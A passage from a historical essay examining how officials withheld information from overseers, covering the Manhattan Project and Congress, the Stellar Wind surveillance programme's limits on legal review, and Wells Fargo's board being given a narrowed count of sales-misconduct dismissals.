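The remaining members voted on broad headings in the War Department's budget. The money came from funds for the army's engineers and from a heading called "Expediting Production". These headings were not false, but they would not have led a member to ask about a new kind of weapon. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a reporter who had looked into the episode, describes passing $800 million this way as "entirely a leadership-driven exploit".

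The project's spending was too large to escape notice. Congress took its questions to Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) told Stimson that the sites employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. When the deficiencies subcommittee asked him about the project in February 1945, he gave the total spent but declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

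Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. War Department officials had talked him out of visiting the Tennessee site in late 1943. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard scientists had persuaded the president to back a plan to break down the atom, and that a barrel of the product could burn Berlin for a year. He thought the story far-fetched, but he threatened to oppose the department's budget and discuss the rumours publicly unless it told him more.

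Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two other congressmen the next day. Patterson told them that the project was the department's most secret and most important, that leading scientists and companies supported it, and that he did not know what it was. If that was true, Patterson could not have told the congressmen what the project was, though Groves, who was also there, could have.

The other two congressmen suggested that Engel might accept a rough breakdown of costs. Patterson recommended giving him the amounts spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". This was a clear case of selective briefing, since every figure could be correct without helping Engel decide whether the project was worth its cost. The House was due to debate the funding within days, so Patterson needed an answer from Stimson by Tuesday night.

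In the end, Stimson and another congressman, John Taber, persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor in return for a promised visit to some of the installations. Wellerstein concludes that Stimson kept Engel out of the secret and that Engel eventually complied. But Engel's threat did get him a visit in May, when he and Taber were among the five members who toured the Tennessee works, and they came back convinced that the money had been well spent. A Senate delegation had to wait until the war was over.

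Officials had a legitimate reason for this secrecy, since each additional person who knew about the project might reveal it to the enemy. According to Wellerstein, the project's leaders also feared that Congress would stop the bomb by cutting off funding or forcing a public debate, whereas the Germans probably couldn't stop it just by finding out about it. To that extent, the leaders were deliberately concealing the project from Congress to prevent it from intervening.

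### Truman's two encounters with the project

Truman first came across the project in 1943, when he chaired a Senate committee investigating war spending. His staff had begun asking about a large plant near Pasco, Washington (Hanford). Stimson telephoned him on 17 June. *Truman* (2005) reposts an excerpt from a transcript of the call, in which Stimson says that the plant is part of a very important secret development and that he is one of "two or three men in the whole world" who know about it. Truman replies, "Well, all right then".

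Stimson was exaggerating. Roosevelt, the five members of his policy group, Groves, the Military Policy Committee and the senior scientists all knew about the project. But his claim made it sound natural not to tell a senator. Truman's committee kept all its powers, but Truman chose not to use them because Stimson, a cabinet member he trusted, had asked him not to.

Patterson recalled in his memo that the committee once decided to visit the Pasco plant and that the War Department refused. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary system of wartime press restrictions, had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. This kept the information from enemy readers, but also from senators who might have learned about the project from the press.

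Truman became vice president in January 1945. His predecessor, Wallace, had sat on the policy group, but Roosevelt never told Truman about the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and on 25 April Stimson and Groves gave the new president his first full briefing. Burr's (2005) collection of documents from the time, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that Groves entered the White House by a back door to avoid reporters.

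Stimson and Groves did not try to mislead Truman in the briefing. Groves brought a long memo covering the science, the factories, the foreign agreements and the plan of operations. It stated that the first bomb should be ready about 1 August and that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan". Stimson brought three pages on what the bomb might mean for the world, including a warning that it could destroy modern civilisation.

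But the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility: Documents*. Groves remembered that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson answered that they could not put it more concisely. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new and surprising information in that time. Truman had suddenly gained full legal power over the bomb and, in principle, access to everything about it, but he had missed three years in which he might have learned which questions to ask.

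### The scientists' two appeals

The project's scientists were not overseers, because they had no formal power to block anything, but they could have been a second source of information for Truman, who was one. He otherwise heard about the bomb mainly from the officials building it. Two groups at the Chicago laboratory tried to reach the government in the summer of 1945.

The first attempt came after the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising Stimson on atomic policy, concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to his staff in Chicago, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Russian scientists already understood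 the basic facts. It also warned that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust any American proposal to control such weapons. It suggested demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, and asked that the country's highest political leaders weigh the question.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton added a covering note objecting that the report left out the lives that using the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson saw the report.

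Senior scientists considered and rejected the Franck Report's central proposal, a demonstration of the bomb. On 16 June 1945 the Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Chicago group had lost an argument among experts, but it could not tell whether any political leader had heard its side. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later compared the feeling to being surrounded by a soundproof wall.

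The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb programme in 1939, then tried to reach Truman directly. In the spring of 1945 he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July.

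Compartmentalization limited how many people could sign Szilard's petition, because many workers did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Teller wrote to Szilard that he did not think it was his place to object to how the military used the bomb, but that he felt entitled to work to lift the secrecy about its broad implications.

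Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves sent it to Stimson's office only in August, where an assistant filed it as secret. It reached neither Stimson nor Truman before Hiroshima. The museum's explanation is that Stimson was still in Europe when it arrived, but this seems doubtful, because notes in Wellerstein's collection record him arguing at a meeting in Washington on 2 August. Either way, the delay under Groves had used up most of the time in which the petition could have mattered.

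Groves also sought evidence against Szilard while the petition was circulating. On 4 July he wrote about him to Winston Churchill's science adviser, in a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945). Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found later lists in the same archive file that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, though the lists have no stated purpose.

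The petition might not have changed Truman's mind. Stimson had already warned him about the danger to civilisation, and by late July Truman was planning to call on Japan to surrender before he used the bomb. But he would have learned from the petition that dozens of the people who built the weapon objected to using it without first giving Japan clear surrender terms, and he could have asked them why.

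### Leaks, spies and speed

The main defence of Groves's system is that the country was at war with enemies who might have built their own bomb. His staff took leaks seriously. According to the *Manhattan District History*, the project's official internal history, they investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943 on, and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules on classified material. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Agents once investigated several clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium, and traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

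These figures do not show that the system failed. There was roughly one leak investigation for every eighty people on Patterson's payroll, and a project that recorded no leaks would probably not have been looking for them. The same history lists about 100 suspected espionage cases, and the project's leaders found no spying by Germany or Japan.

Secrecy did not keep information about the project from the Soviet Union. In early 1943 American agents discovered that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to Communist Party members, who gave it to a Soviet diplomat. By April 1944 a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from the Chicago laboratory. The most useful spying took place at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an army sergeant, David Greenglass, passed on secrets. Counterintelligence staff did not learn of the Los Alamos spying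 until after the war.

Groves told Truman in April 1945 that Russia had been seeking information since early 1943 and that the army and the FBI were watching carefully. He did not mention the spies at Los Alamos because he did not know about them. The official history, which Groves commissioned in late 1944 (Department of Energy, *Manhattan District History*), stated in a page released seventy years later that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). An overseer who asked whether the secret was safe would have received an honest but wrong answer.

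Soviet intelligence therefore knew more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress. When Truman told Joseph Stalin on 24 July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin reacted calmly. *Truman Informs Stalin* attributes this to the reports he had received from Fuchs and others. Groves still had a reason not to tell all of Congress, since that might have informed Germany and Japan as well. But the Soviet spying weakens the claim that keeping the secret from foreign powers required keeping it from Congress, because the spies got it from inside the project, where Groves's control was strongest.

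One piece of evidence suggests that the danger of a leak from Congress was real. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism to keep the story out of print. The anecdote was passed along several times before it was recorded, but if it is accurate, even a group of seven chosen leaders nearly leaked the secret.

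Secrecy can also be defended on the grounds that it sped up the work. *The Manhattan Project* calls it "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. He committed hundreds of millions of dollars to three unproven processes and skipped the usual pilot plants, which later caused shutdowns. A congressional committee might well have asked him to slow down. Whether a slower project would have been better depends on how much one thinks the bomb shortened the war.

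Dividing information inside the project may have delayed the bomb. Szilard told Congress after the war that the Americans could have had it eighteen months earlier if compartments had not separated people who each held part of the reasoning that showed how to produce enough uranium-235. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Franck conceded that the army had to be strict but thought the policy had wasted talent and time. Groves believed the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

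Szilard's figure of eighteen months is one critic's estimate, and he disliked Groves's system from the start. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that the scientists' accounts tend to miss something Groves understood, which is that their work was crucial but only one of many parts of the project. A rule that slowed down a physicist in Chicago could still suit a general coordinating factories across the country. Avoiding Congress sped up the project, but that gain did not require restricting communication between laboratories. Groves could have decided how much to tell legislators separately from how much to let the scientists tell each other.

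The last defence is that Congress consented through its leaders, an arrangement used again for the surveillance programme after 2001. The seven leaders knew the project's purpose and cost and could have refused, so their consent was more than a formality. But everything they knew came from Stimson and the officials who accompanied him, and they had promised not to share it with the colleagues and committee staff who might have helped them check it. Other members did not know what they were consenting to, so they had agreed only to trust their leaders.

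### Did the secrecy change any decision?

Congress would probably have funded the project even if all its members had known what it was for. Everyone in Congress who learned its purpose, or toured its factories, supported it afterwards. But officials had a large say in which members were told or allowed to visit. Patterson proposed that congressional leaders choose visitors of "outstanding discretion and reliability", and Groves guided the tour himself. These members' support is some evidence of how Congress would have voted, but they were picked partly for their willingness to cooperate. A public debate in 1944 would also have included people who thought the money should be spent elsewhere, and nobody can say how it would have ended.

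Historians disagree more sharply about the use of the bomb, and Burr summarises their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin have argued that Truman made "a real decision", choosing among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. If Bernstein or Norris is right, the timing of the late briefing mattered more than its omissions. By 25 April the army had trained a bomber group, and its first units were about to leave for their Pacific base. A president who had known about the bomb since 1943 could have questioned the plan while it was still being written.

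Written approvals are also hard to find for some of the project's largest steps. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) assumed that Roosevelt or Truman must have approved the first test explosion, but when he searched for proof, he found the documentary trail elusive. He suggested that the decision may have been made gradually, as new data arrived. An overseer can miss the chance to make a decision this way even if no one hides it, because there is never a single point at which someone asks for approval.

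Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood what he was approving. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he and Stimson had agreed to spare Kyoto and that the target would be "a purely military one", so that the bomb would kill soldiers and not women and children. Most historians have doubted that he could have believed this, but Wellerstein thinks he did, because Truman took sparing Kyoto to mean bombing a military base instead of a city. A telegram Truman saw on 24 July could also have misled him about the timing. It gave 6 August as the date for the first bomb of the tested type and 24 August for the next, but a bomb of a different, untested type would be ready at nearly the same time as the first.

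Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order to strike. Stimson and Marshall approved it, and Wellerstein suspects that they would not necessarily have thought Truman wanted or needed to see it. On this reading, Truman's subordinates judged for themselves what he needed to know, much as Groves's rule had taught everyone on the project to do, and nobody set out to deceive him. Wellerstein acknowledges that he is interpreting incomplete records, and that most historians assume someone must have shown Truman the order.

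Truman's next decision gives the argument some support. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready for use within about a week. Marshall wrote on the report that no one was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan was by then moving towards surrender, so he had other reasons to wait. But he had the same legal authority a week earlier, and had since learned what the bomb did to a city.

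## The US surveillance programme after September 2001

Unlike the Manhattan Project, the secret surveillance programme that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had a law to govern it and a court to apply that law. It also had lawyers and inspectors whose job was to check it. They all kept their posts, but most could not do that job because the White House decided who was allowed to know about the programme.

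President George W. Bush created the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind, on 4 October 2001 with an order to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA collected the contents of international calls and emails when it had grounds to link one party to terrorism. It also collected bulk records of who had called or emailed whom. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needed an order from a special court for surveillance of this kind inside the United States. Bush relied on his own authority instead. He signed 43 orders for the programme in all, renewing it every month or two until the last order expired in February 2007.

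Inspectors general from five agencies later reviewed the programme and published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) wrote a much longer account of that department's part, *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). This account remained secret until the office released a partly declassified version (DOJ OIG, 2015). The office released a fuller version after The New York Times sued for it (DOJ OIG, 2016).

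### Who controlled the list

Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told DOJ OIG that Bush wanted a "close hold" on the programme. He said the president personally decided every request to give access to someone who was not needed to operate it, including Justice Department officials. Many of these requests went through David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, who had drafted the first order. One official later called Addington the "gatekeeper".

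The NSA could brief its own operational staff on the programme, but its director, Michael Hayden, needed White House approval to brief a member of Congress, a judge of the surveillance court or the NSA's inspector general. It was therefore much easier to bring in people to run the programme than people to check it. When the first order arrived, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 people in a conference room. Until May 2003, the White House allowed only three people at the Justice Department, outside the FBI, to know about the programme. The table shows those three and the next three people the White House admitted to review the programme's legality.

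| Read in | Official | Position | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | John Ashcroft | Attorney general | Certified the programme as lawful the same day |
| October 2001 | John Yoo | Deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel | Wrote the legal opinions |
| January 2002 | James Baker | Head of the office that applied to the surveillance court | Insisted that the court be told |
| May 2003 | Patrick Philbin | Yoo's successor as adviser on the programme | Found flaws in the opinions |
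| November 2003 | Jack Goldsmith | Head of the Office of Legal Counsel | Told the White House that parts of the programme lacked legal support |
| February 2004 | James Comey | Deputy attorney general | Refused to recertify those parts |

Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff access to the programme, but it never did. Gonzales recalled Ashcroft complaining that this was "inconvenient", but Gonzales never had the impression that it made the department's legal advice worse.

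### An opinion that few could read

Ashcroft certified the first order before anyone had written a legal opinion on the programme. According to Daniel Levin, an aide, Ashcroft said that someone had "pushed" the order in front of him and told him to sign. Yoo's opinion followed on 2 November, four weeks after the programme began.

Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He noted in the opinion that it had not gone through his office's usual review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. Two deputies normally checked an opinion before it went to the head of the office. But the White House never gave Jay Bybee, who headed the office for most of this period, access to the programme, and he learned of Yoo's work on it from the news.

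A second reader might have noticed large gaps in Yoo's analysis. Yoo did not mention that FISA lets the government conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown*, a leading Supreme Court case on the limits of a president's wartime powers. More fundamentally, his successors found that he had not accurately described some of what the NSA was doing.

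The NSA's lawyers knew how the collection worked, but they were not allowed to read the opinion. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked Addington for a copy within weeks of the first order. Addington refused and read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure phone line. When the NSA's inspector general asked for the opinions in late 2003 to use in an audit, Addington "bit [his] head off", according to Goldsmith, who was present.

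Each agency could therefore take comfort from the other. Deitz told Hayden that he thought the programme was lawful, although he had never seen the full argument. Another NSA lawyer told DOJ OIG that what mattered to him was whether "Justice was comfortable with it". Ashcroft's signature reassured Hayden. No law required that signature, but Gonzales said it was useful because it would reassure the NSA and would help if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme. Goldsmith thought the NSA might have caught Yoo's mistakes early if it had seen his work.

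The NSA's inspector general checked whether staff followed the president's orders, for example by reviewing files on the people they targeted. The inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse, according to the Offices of the Inspectors General, but could not properly examine whether the orders themselves were lawful without seeing the legal opinions.

The regular renewals were a weaker check than they looked, because the memos supporting them were not designed to help a lawyer decide against renewal. Before each renewal, the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed a memo on the terrorist threat to judge whether the programme was still reasonable. At first, the CIA analysts who wrote these memos did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph stating that terrorists were able and willing to attack again. A senior White House official had originally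 supplied the wording. CIA lawyers sent drafts back if they did not make a compelling case for renewal. Staff called them the "scary memos", though the threat was real and analysts said they had overwhelming evidence of it.

### One judge at a time

Baker, whose office prepared the government's applications to the surveillance court, found out about the programme by accident. A few weeks after the attacks, an FBI colleague told him that "something spooky" was going on. He then noticed a passage in a draft application that did not give the source of its information. Nobody at the FBI would tell him the source, so he refused to file the application. Levin persuaded the White House to give Baker access to the programme.

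Baker thought the court should know that some of the applications it received drew on the programme. On 17 January 2002 Ashcroft signed a memo ordering him to keep filing applications without telling the court about the programme while Ashcroft considered the question. Levin had suggested the memo, and Baker had drafted it as a temporary measure. But when another application arrived that relied on the programme, Baker consulted the department's ethics office, which told him he owed the court full candour because no opposing lawyer would be there to object. He refused to sign the application. Levin took it to a judge's home instead, mentioning only a "special classified program", and the judge approved it without asking questions. Addington said Baker should be fired.

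Officials then agreed that they could not keep handling applications this way. On 31 January they briefed the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, and made clear they were not asking him to approve the programme. In May they briefed his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. She asked about the president's authority, and Yoo replied with a letter that she had to read at the White House, without taking notes or keeping a copy.

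These judges had little power over the programme, but they could control what came into their court. Lamberth had every application that used information from the programme sent to him. Kollar-Kotelly made Baker's office remove the information from applications, and she wanted to be told whenever removing it weakened the case for surveillance.

Even then, she depended on what Baker knew. He told her that once the NSA's tips had passed through the FBI, they were like "salt in soup" and nobody could trace them in time. He did not know that the FBI and the NSA had some ability to trace them, and few people in the system could have corrected him. She added an FBI check to the procedure in March 2004.

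She repeatedly asked the government to brief the court's other judges, but it refused, citing the need for the strictest secrecy. Until January 2006 only the presiding judge knew about the programme. Some of Baker's own lawyers were uneasy about changes to their applications that he could not explain. His acting deputy, Peggy Skelly-Nolen, had to reassign their cases.

### What the briefed legislators could do

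White House officials and Hayden first briefed Congress on 25 October 2001. They told the four senior members of the House and Senate intelligence committees, fewer than the seven congressional leaders who learned about the atomic bomb in 1944. The Offices of the Inspectors General count about 49 briefings to members "and their staff" by January 2007. Only 17 took place before The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, roughly one every three months, compared with one every twelve days afterwards.

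Whether a legislator could bring an aide or take notes matters a great deal in a programme this technical. The inspectors' count includes staff but does not separate their briefings from those for members, and their public report mentions no ban on notes like the one the White House imposed on Kollar-Kotelly. But even with an aide and notes, members would, like the leaders briefed in 1944, have heard about the programme from the people running it and been unable to consult colleagues who had not been briefed. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the programme, but under those conditions this is weak evidence that they approved.

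The clearest example came on 10 March 2004, during the dispute described below. The Justice Department had concluded that parts of the programme lacked legal support, and Bush told Cheney to inform the leaders of Congress. Eight of them met Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden and other officials in the White House Situation Room. Nobody invited the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about its objections only from people who disagreed with those objections.

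Gonzales later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who were all there, denied there was a consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors did not interview the legislators, so their report does not settle who was right. Either way, the leaders could not have stopped the programme that afternoon by objecting. They would have needed to change the law or cut off funding, which required votes from members who did not know about the programme.

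### The lawyers who looked again

Yoo left the department in May 2003. Philbin, who replaced him as adviser on the programme, read the old opinions and soon noticed that Yoo had not mentioned the 15-day rule. Philbin, who had practised telecommunications law, visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the collection worked. In August he told Ashcroft that the legal reasoning was faulty but that its conclusions would probably survive, so Ashcroft could keep certifying the programme while Philbin wrote a new opinion.

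Philbin wanted Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, to sign that opinion. Addington made Philbin justify giving Goldsmith access to the programme, and told him he would have been "fine" with keeping Goldsmith out. Goldsmith was briefed for about five minutes and said afterwards that the programme did not seem so bad, but he changed his mind after studying it for three weeks. In December he and Philbin warned Gonzales and Addington that the programme might not survive in its current form. Goldsmith asked them to give Comey access too, so that Comey could help him make the case, and they agreed in late January.

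In early March 2004 the dispute came to a head:

- **5 March.** Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey had taken over his powers. Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". When Goldsmith and Philbin reread them to check, they concluded that Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities, so they could not write the letter.
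- **9 March.** Cheney warned Comey that he would put thousands of lives at risk if he did not recertify the programme. Comey still refused to approve the disputed parts.
- **10 March.** After the meeting with congressional leaders, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the renewal order to Ashcroft's hospital room. According to Comey, Ashcroft described his legal concerns and then said that Comey was the attorney general, not he.
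- **11 March.** Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's.

Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, all drafted resignation letters. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Bush's reaction led Comey to think that nobody had fully informed the president of the department's concerns, although White House staff had known about them for weeks. Gonzales later told DOJ OIG that he would not have taken such concerns to Bush earlier, because there was nothing yet for Bush to act on. Bush controlled the list, but he too relied on what his staff chose to tell him.

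On 17 March Bush modified some of the disputed activities and stopped others. The department had also raised concerns about the interception of international calls and emails, which Bush acknowledged in 2005, but the hospital visit and the threatened resignations were not about that part of the programme. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion that defended the remaining programme on a new basis, arguing that Congress had permitted it by authorising military force after the attacks. Ashcroft wrote that month that he had been certifying some of the activities under a "misimpression" of what they were. He had done so about twenty times by December 2003.

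### Was it access, or the people?

Philbin found the first flaws because he doubted the opinions and went to see how the programme worked, not because the White House had let more lawyers in. He had taken Yoo's place, which left three people with access at the Justice Department outside the FBI, no more than before. Goldsmith thought that "ninety-nine out of a hundred" lawyers in his position would simply have relied on the existing opinions.

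Baker's experience also shows that access was not enough. He had read Yoo's opinion by January 2002, thought it was flawed, and noticed that it left out *Youngstown*, but he had neither the authority nor the staff to challenge it. He succeeded with the court because his office prepared the applications and he could refuse to sign them.

Giving more people access to the programme mattered more once Philbin had found the problems. Until Goldsmith joined him, he could discuss the law only with Ashcroft, and he thought that a new opinion would lack credibility without Goldsmith's signature. Comey then had the seniority to refuse to certify the programme. If the White House had given only Philbin access, his legal analysis might have had no effect, however good it was.

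Luck also played a part. According to Goldsmith, the White House had wanted Yoo to become head of the Office of Legal Counsel, but Ashcroft blocked the appointment. If Yoo had got the job, the same number of lawyers could have had access in 2004 without anyone reopening the question. It may also have been easier to question an emergency measure two years after the attacks than two weeks after them.

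Because Goldsmith and Philbin gained access only after the programme had begun, they applied an easier legal test. Comey explained that when the government is considering a new action, its lawyers ask what the best reading of the law is, but for a programme already under way they ask only whether reasonable arguments support continuing it. Parts of the programme failed even the easier test. If more lawyers had reviewed the programme in October 2001, it would have faced the stricter one.

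The lawyers did not gain a veto either. Bush showed on 11 March that he could proceed without their signature, and Goldsmith himself advised Comey that the president's decision bound the whole executive branch. The prospect of mass resignations probably changed Bush's mind. The lawyers could credibly threaten to resign because they knew what they were objecting to, while most of the surveillance court and most of Congress still knew nothing about the programme.

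### The case for a small circle

In late 2001, officials feared a second wave of attacks, and terrorists who learned how the NSA was watching them could have changed how they communicated. Hayden and others thought FISA's procedures were too slow for the threat. Hayden said the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers if it had existed before September 2001. In his book *War by Other Means*, Yoo wrote that operational security had changed some of his office's usual procedures, and that being unable to consult his superiors had put him in a difficult position.

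These are good reasons for keeping the programme secret from the public, but less convincing ones for keeping it from Bybee or Thompson, when dozens of NSA staff already knew about it. The same administration let more lawyers work on its programme for interrogating detainees, which was also highly secret. DOJ OIG found that at least three lawyers from Yoo's office worked on or supervised the legal analysis for that programme, and that Yoo regularly consulted lawyers elsewhere in government. This suggests that secrecy did not require leaving the work to one lawyer, though it doesn't prove that more lawyers reach better answers.

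Limiting access to a small group also made the programme less useful. CIA officials said that too many of the people given access were senior managers and too few were analysts who could use the information. FBI agents received telephone numbers to investigate with so little explanation that one called the leads "stupid". The Offices of the Inspectors General reported that the programme had some value in particular investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's work against terrorism.

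The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer for the first legal review, and concluded that White House restrictions had undermined the department's ability to do its job. The inspector general also said Ashcroft had been responsible for recognising that he needed more help and for trying to get it, but could not establish how hard he had tried because he declined to be interviewed.

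Yoo declined as well, and Addington did not respond, so the motive for the restrictions remains uncertain. Some of the withholding was clearly deliberate, such as Ashcroft's order not to tell the court and Addington's refusal to share the opinions, but the record does not show whether Addington mainly feared leaks or feared what a second lawyer would say. The same restrictions hindered those who wanted to investigate the lawyers' conduct. In 2006 Gonzales, by then attorney general, asked Bush to give security clearances to the department's professional-responsibility lawyers so that they could examine how its attorneys had handled the programme, but Bush initially refused.

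## Wells Fargo's board and the sales scandal

Wells Fargo's directors faced no secrecy rule and could ask for any document the bank held, unlike the lawyers and judges whom the White House kept out of its surveillance programme. Yet in early 2016 the directors still believed that the bank had dismissed around 230 people over faked sales, mostly in Southern California. The bank's own investigators had been keeping count, and the true number was in the thousands.

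The misconduct took place in Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt had run since 2007. The Community Bank set sales targets for every branch and ranked employees against them daily. Its leaders privately called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, employees opened accounts without customers' permission. Some briefly moved customers' money into the new accounts to make the accounts look used, or changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach them.

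The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, charged five former executives in January 2020. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* cites a consultant's estimate of about 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts between 2009 and 2016. It also puts the retail bank's share of the company's profits at 55 to 60%, which helps explain why few people wanted to challenge Tolstedt.

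Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the fullest account of what the board knew. Four independent directors produced it with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents.

### What the directors asked, and what they heard

In most quarters before 2014, the bank's internal auditors mentioned sales misconduct, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud, in their report to the board's audit committee. The report was 50 to 150 pages long. Management also sent the board a quarterly list of the company's top risks, which typically had 20 to 40 entries but did not include sales practices.

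In October and December 2013, the Los Angeles Times published two articles about the bank's sales culture. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, told the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, to get involved and keep the committee informed. From February 2014, management listed sales practices as a "High" risk.

Hernandez wanted Tolstedt to address whether the pressure of sales targets caused bad behaviour. Tolstedt was due to do so in April 2014, but she was called for jury duty and did not present to the board committee until a year later. Also in April 2014, a committee of senior executives learned that the retail bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales violations in 2013. The executives learned this because Loughlin asked, and nobody passed the number on to the directors.

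Over the rest of 2014, the directors heard that things were improving. In December, Loughlin wrote to Hernandez that there was a "good story" to tell on sales practices, but that he did not think the committee wanted to hear good stories. Hernandez replied that it wanted to hear this one. In February 2015, management lowered the risk rating to "Medium", and the internal auditors told the audit committee that their reviews had found the controls effective.

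Tolstedt finally appeared on 28 April 2015. She reported that 93% of branches had "Acceptable" scores for the quality of their sales, and that ethics hotline complaints about sales had fallen by 10%. The committee found her report superficial, and Hernandez asked for her to come back. Six days later the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

### The figure that disappeared

For its next meeting, on 19 May, the committee this time asked specifically how many people the retail bank had dismissed for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, read a draft of the briefing memo and told the drafting team to add the number and percentage of employees dismissed, along with the number of improper accounts.

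The next draft stated that the bank had dismissed about 1% of its retail employees for sales violations in 2013 and 2014. A lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and somebody deleted it during a conference call. Every participant Shearman & Sterling interviewed claimed not to remember why. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer, argued with Tolstedt's support that the figure was unreliable. But the head of internal investigations had defended the data and supplied the underlying counts.

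At the meeting, the directors heard that an investigation that began in Southern California and spread across the retail bank had led to 230 dismissals. This was accurate, but the investigation had looked only for extreme cases of two kinds of misconduct: altered phone numbers and sham deposits. Phone number changes counted as extreme only if an employee had made 50 suspicious ones in three months. Tolstedt also told the committee that the cause was deliberate wrongdoing by individuals and that the bank's controls worked.

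Hernandez attacked the 50-change threshold, and a participant wrote afterwards that the committee felt blindsided by the disclosure of even 230 dismissals. Several directors left believing that dismissals for all sales misconduct totalled between 200 and 300. Like the board that saw five passes out of ten tests, they had received an accurate count of only the part management had chosen. They were worse off in one respect, because they had asked for the full total and did not realise they hadn't received it.

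Press accounts often set the 230 beside the 5,300 dismissals that became public in September 2016. The two numbers cover different periods and different kinds of misconduct:

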